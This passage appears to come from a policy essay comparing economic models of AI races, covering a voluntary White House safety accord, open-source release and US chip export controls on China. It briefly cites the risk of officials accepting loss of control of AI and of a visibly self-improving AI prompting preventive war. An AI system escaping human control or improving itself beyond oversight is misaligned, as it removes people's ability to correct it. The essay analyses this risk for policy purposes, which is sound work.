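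The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with neither motive. It asks each company for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary and carries no penalties, but Gan notes that making the four steps law would still let the companies choose their speed. Better safety research would help, but labs would respond by racing faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. A pledge by a single company would also achieve little. If one of the three labs cut its research to the level of the common rule, the others would go only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent.

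If auditors made restraint visible, companies might slow down together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's work. Gan's model cannot capture this argument for the accord, because each lab in it chooses one level of research for the whole race and never reacts to the others. However, the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so it currently does little to make restraint visible. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. If the share of computing power that companies devote to research stays the same over the following year, that would support Gan's model.

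Gan also finds that open source could slow the race. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of moving the common frontier. Labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Today's open releases are far from this, because they arrive months late and leave much research private. They also make capabilities available to people who might misuse them.

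### A test case: export controls

American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China are meant to widen the gap between the two countries, or at least to stop it from closing. The US government has loosened them several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips under certain conditions. Tighter controls would make the race safer according to some of the models but not others.

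| Model | Likely effect of a wider gap | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Staged race | China eases off or quits | How high the stakes are compared with running costs |
| Liu | China gambles on unusual research, then quits if the gap becomes too wide | Whether promising long shots exist |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader can afford more safety | The better performer always winning |
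| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Less risk in a decisive race, slightly more if luck matters a lot | Decisiveness |
| Stafford and colleagues | More risk, unless China falls too far behind to deploy anything useful | Enmity and China's remaining capability |
| Roussel and colleagues | The United States becomes readier to pause and China less ready | How bad both think a disaster would be |
| Stafford and Trager | A deal to share knowledge becomes possible at a medium gap and fails at a wide one | The value of basic AI knowledge |

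Part of the disagreement is about how far the controls can move the gap. In the distillation example, if a chip shortage slowed China's own research from 70 to 50 percent of the American speed, the gap would settle at 6 months instead of 3.6. Even if China's own research stopped completely, the gap could not exceed a year as long as China kept learning from American models at the same rate. Fewer chips would probably slow that learning too, but a very wide gap would still require better protection against distillation and theft.

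A gap of six months to a year seems unlikely to discourage a government that believes its security is at stake, and it would not leave China without useful AI, given what open models can already do. That puts tighter controls in the range where Stafford and colleagues expect the most danger if enmity is high. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, the slogan implies an enmity above 1. If Chinese leaders do not see the race this way, the danger is much smaller, and the extra time may be worth having.

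The case for controls also depends on the United States using its lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the country time for extra alignment work at the critical moment. But several competing American companies share the lead over China. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, how careful a leader can be depends on the gap to its nearest rival. Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI, and setting China further back would not change the gap between them. The extra months would improve safety only if something else, such as a common rule, stopped the American companies from racing each other.

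None of these models includes the possibility that the laggard attacks the leader or seizes what it lacks. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. They consider a preventive strike between nuclear powers improbable, but less so if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. A policy that widens the gap between leader and laggard could therefore reduce the risk of an AI accident while raising the risk of war.

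Researchers can compare the theories by studying past and future changes to the controls. If the discouragement argument is right, Chinese companies should invest more in frontier research after Washington loosens the rules and less after it tightens them. Liu's model predicts that tighter rules would push them towards unconventional chips and methods. If Stafford and colleagues are right, Chinese developers should spend less time testing their models before release when the rules tighten, and more when they loosen. Outsiders can already observe some of this in investment figures, technical papers and the safety results that developers publish with their models.
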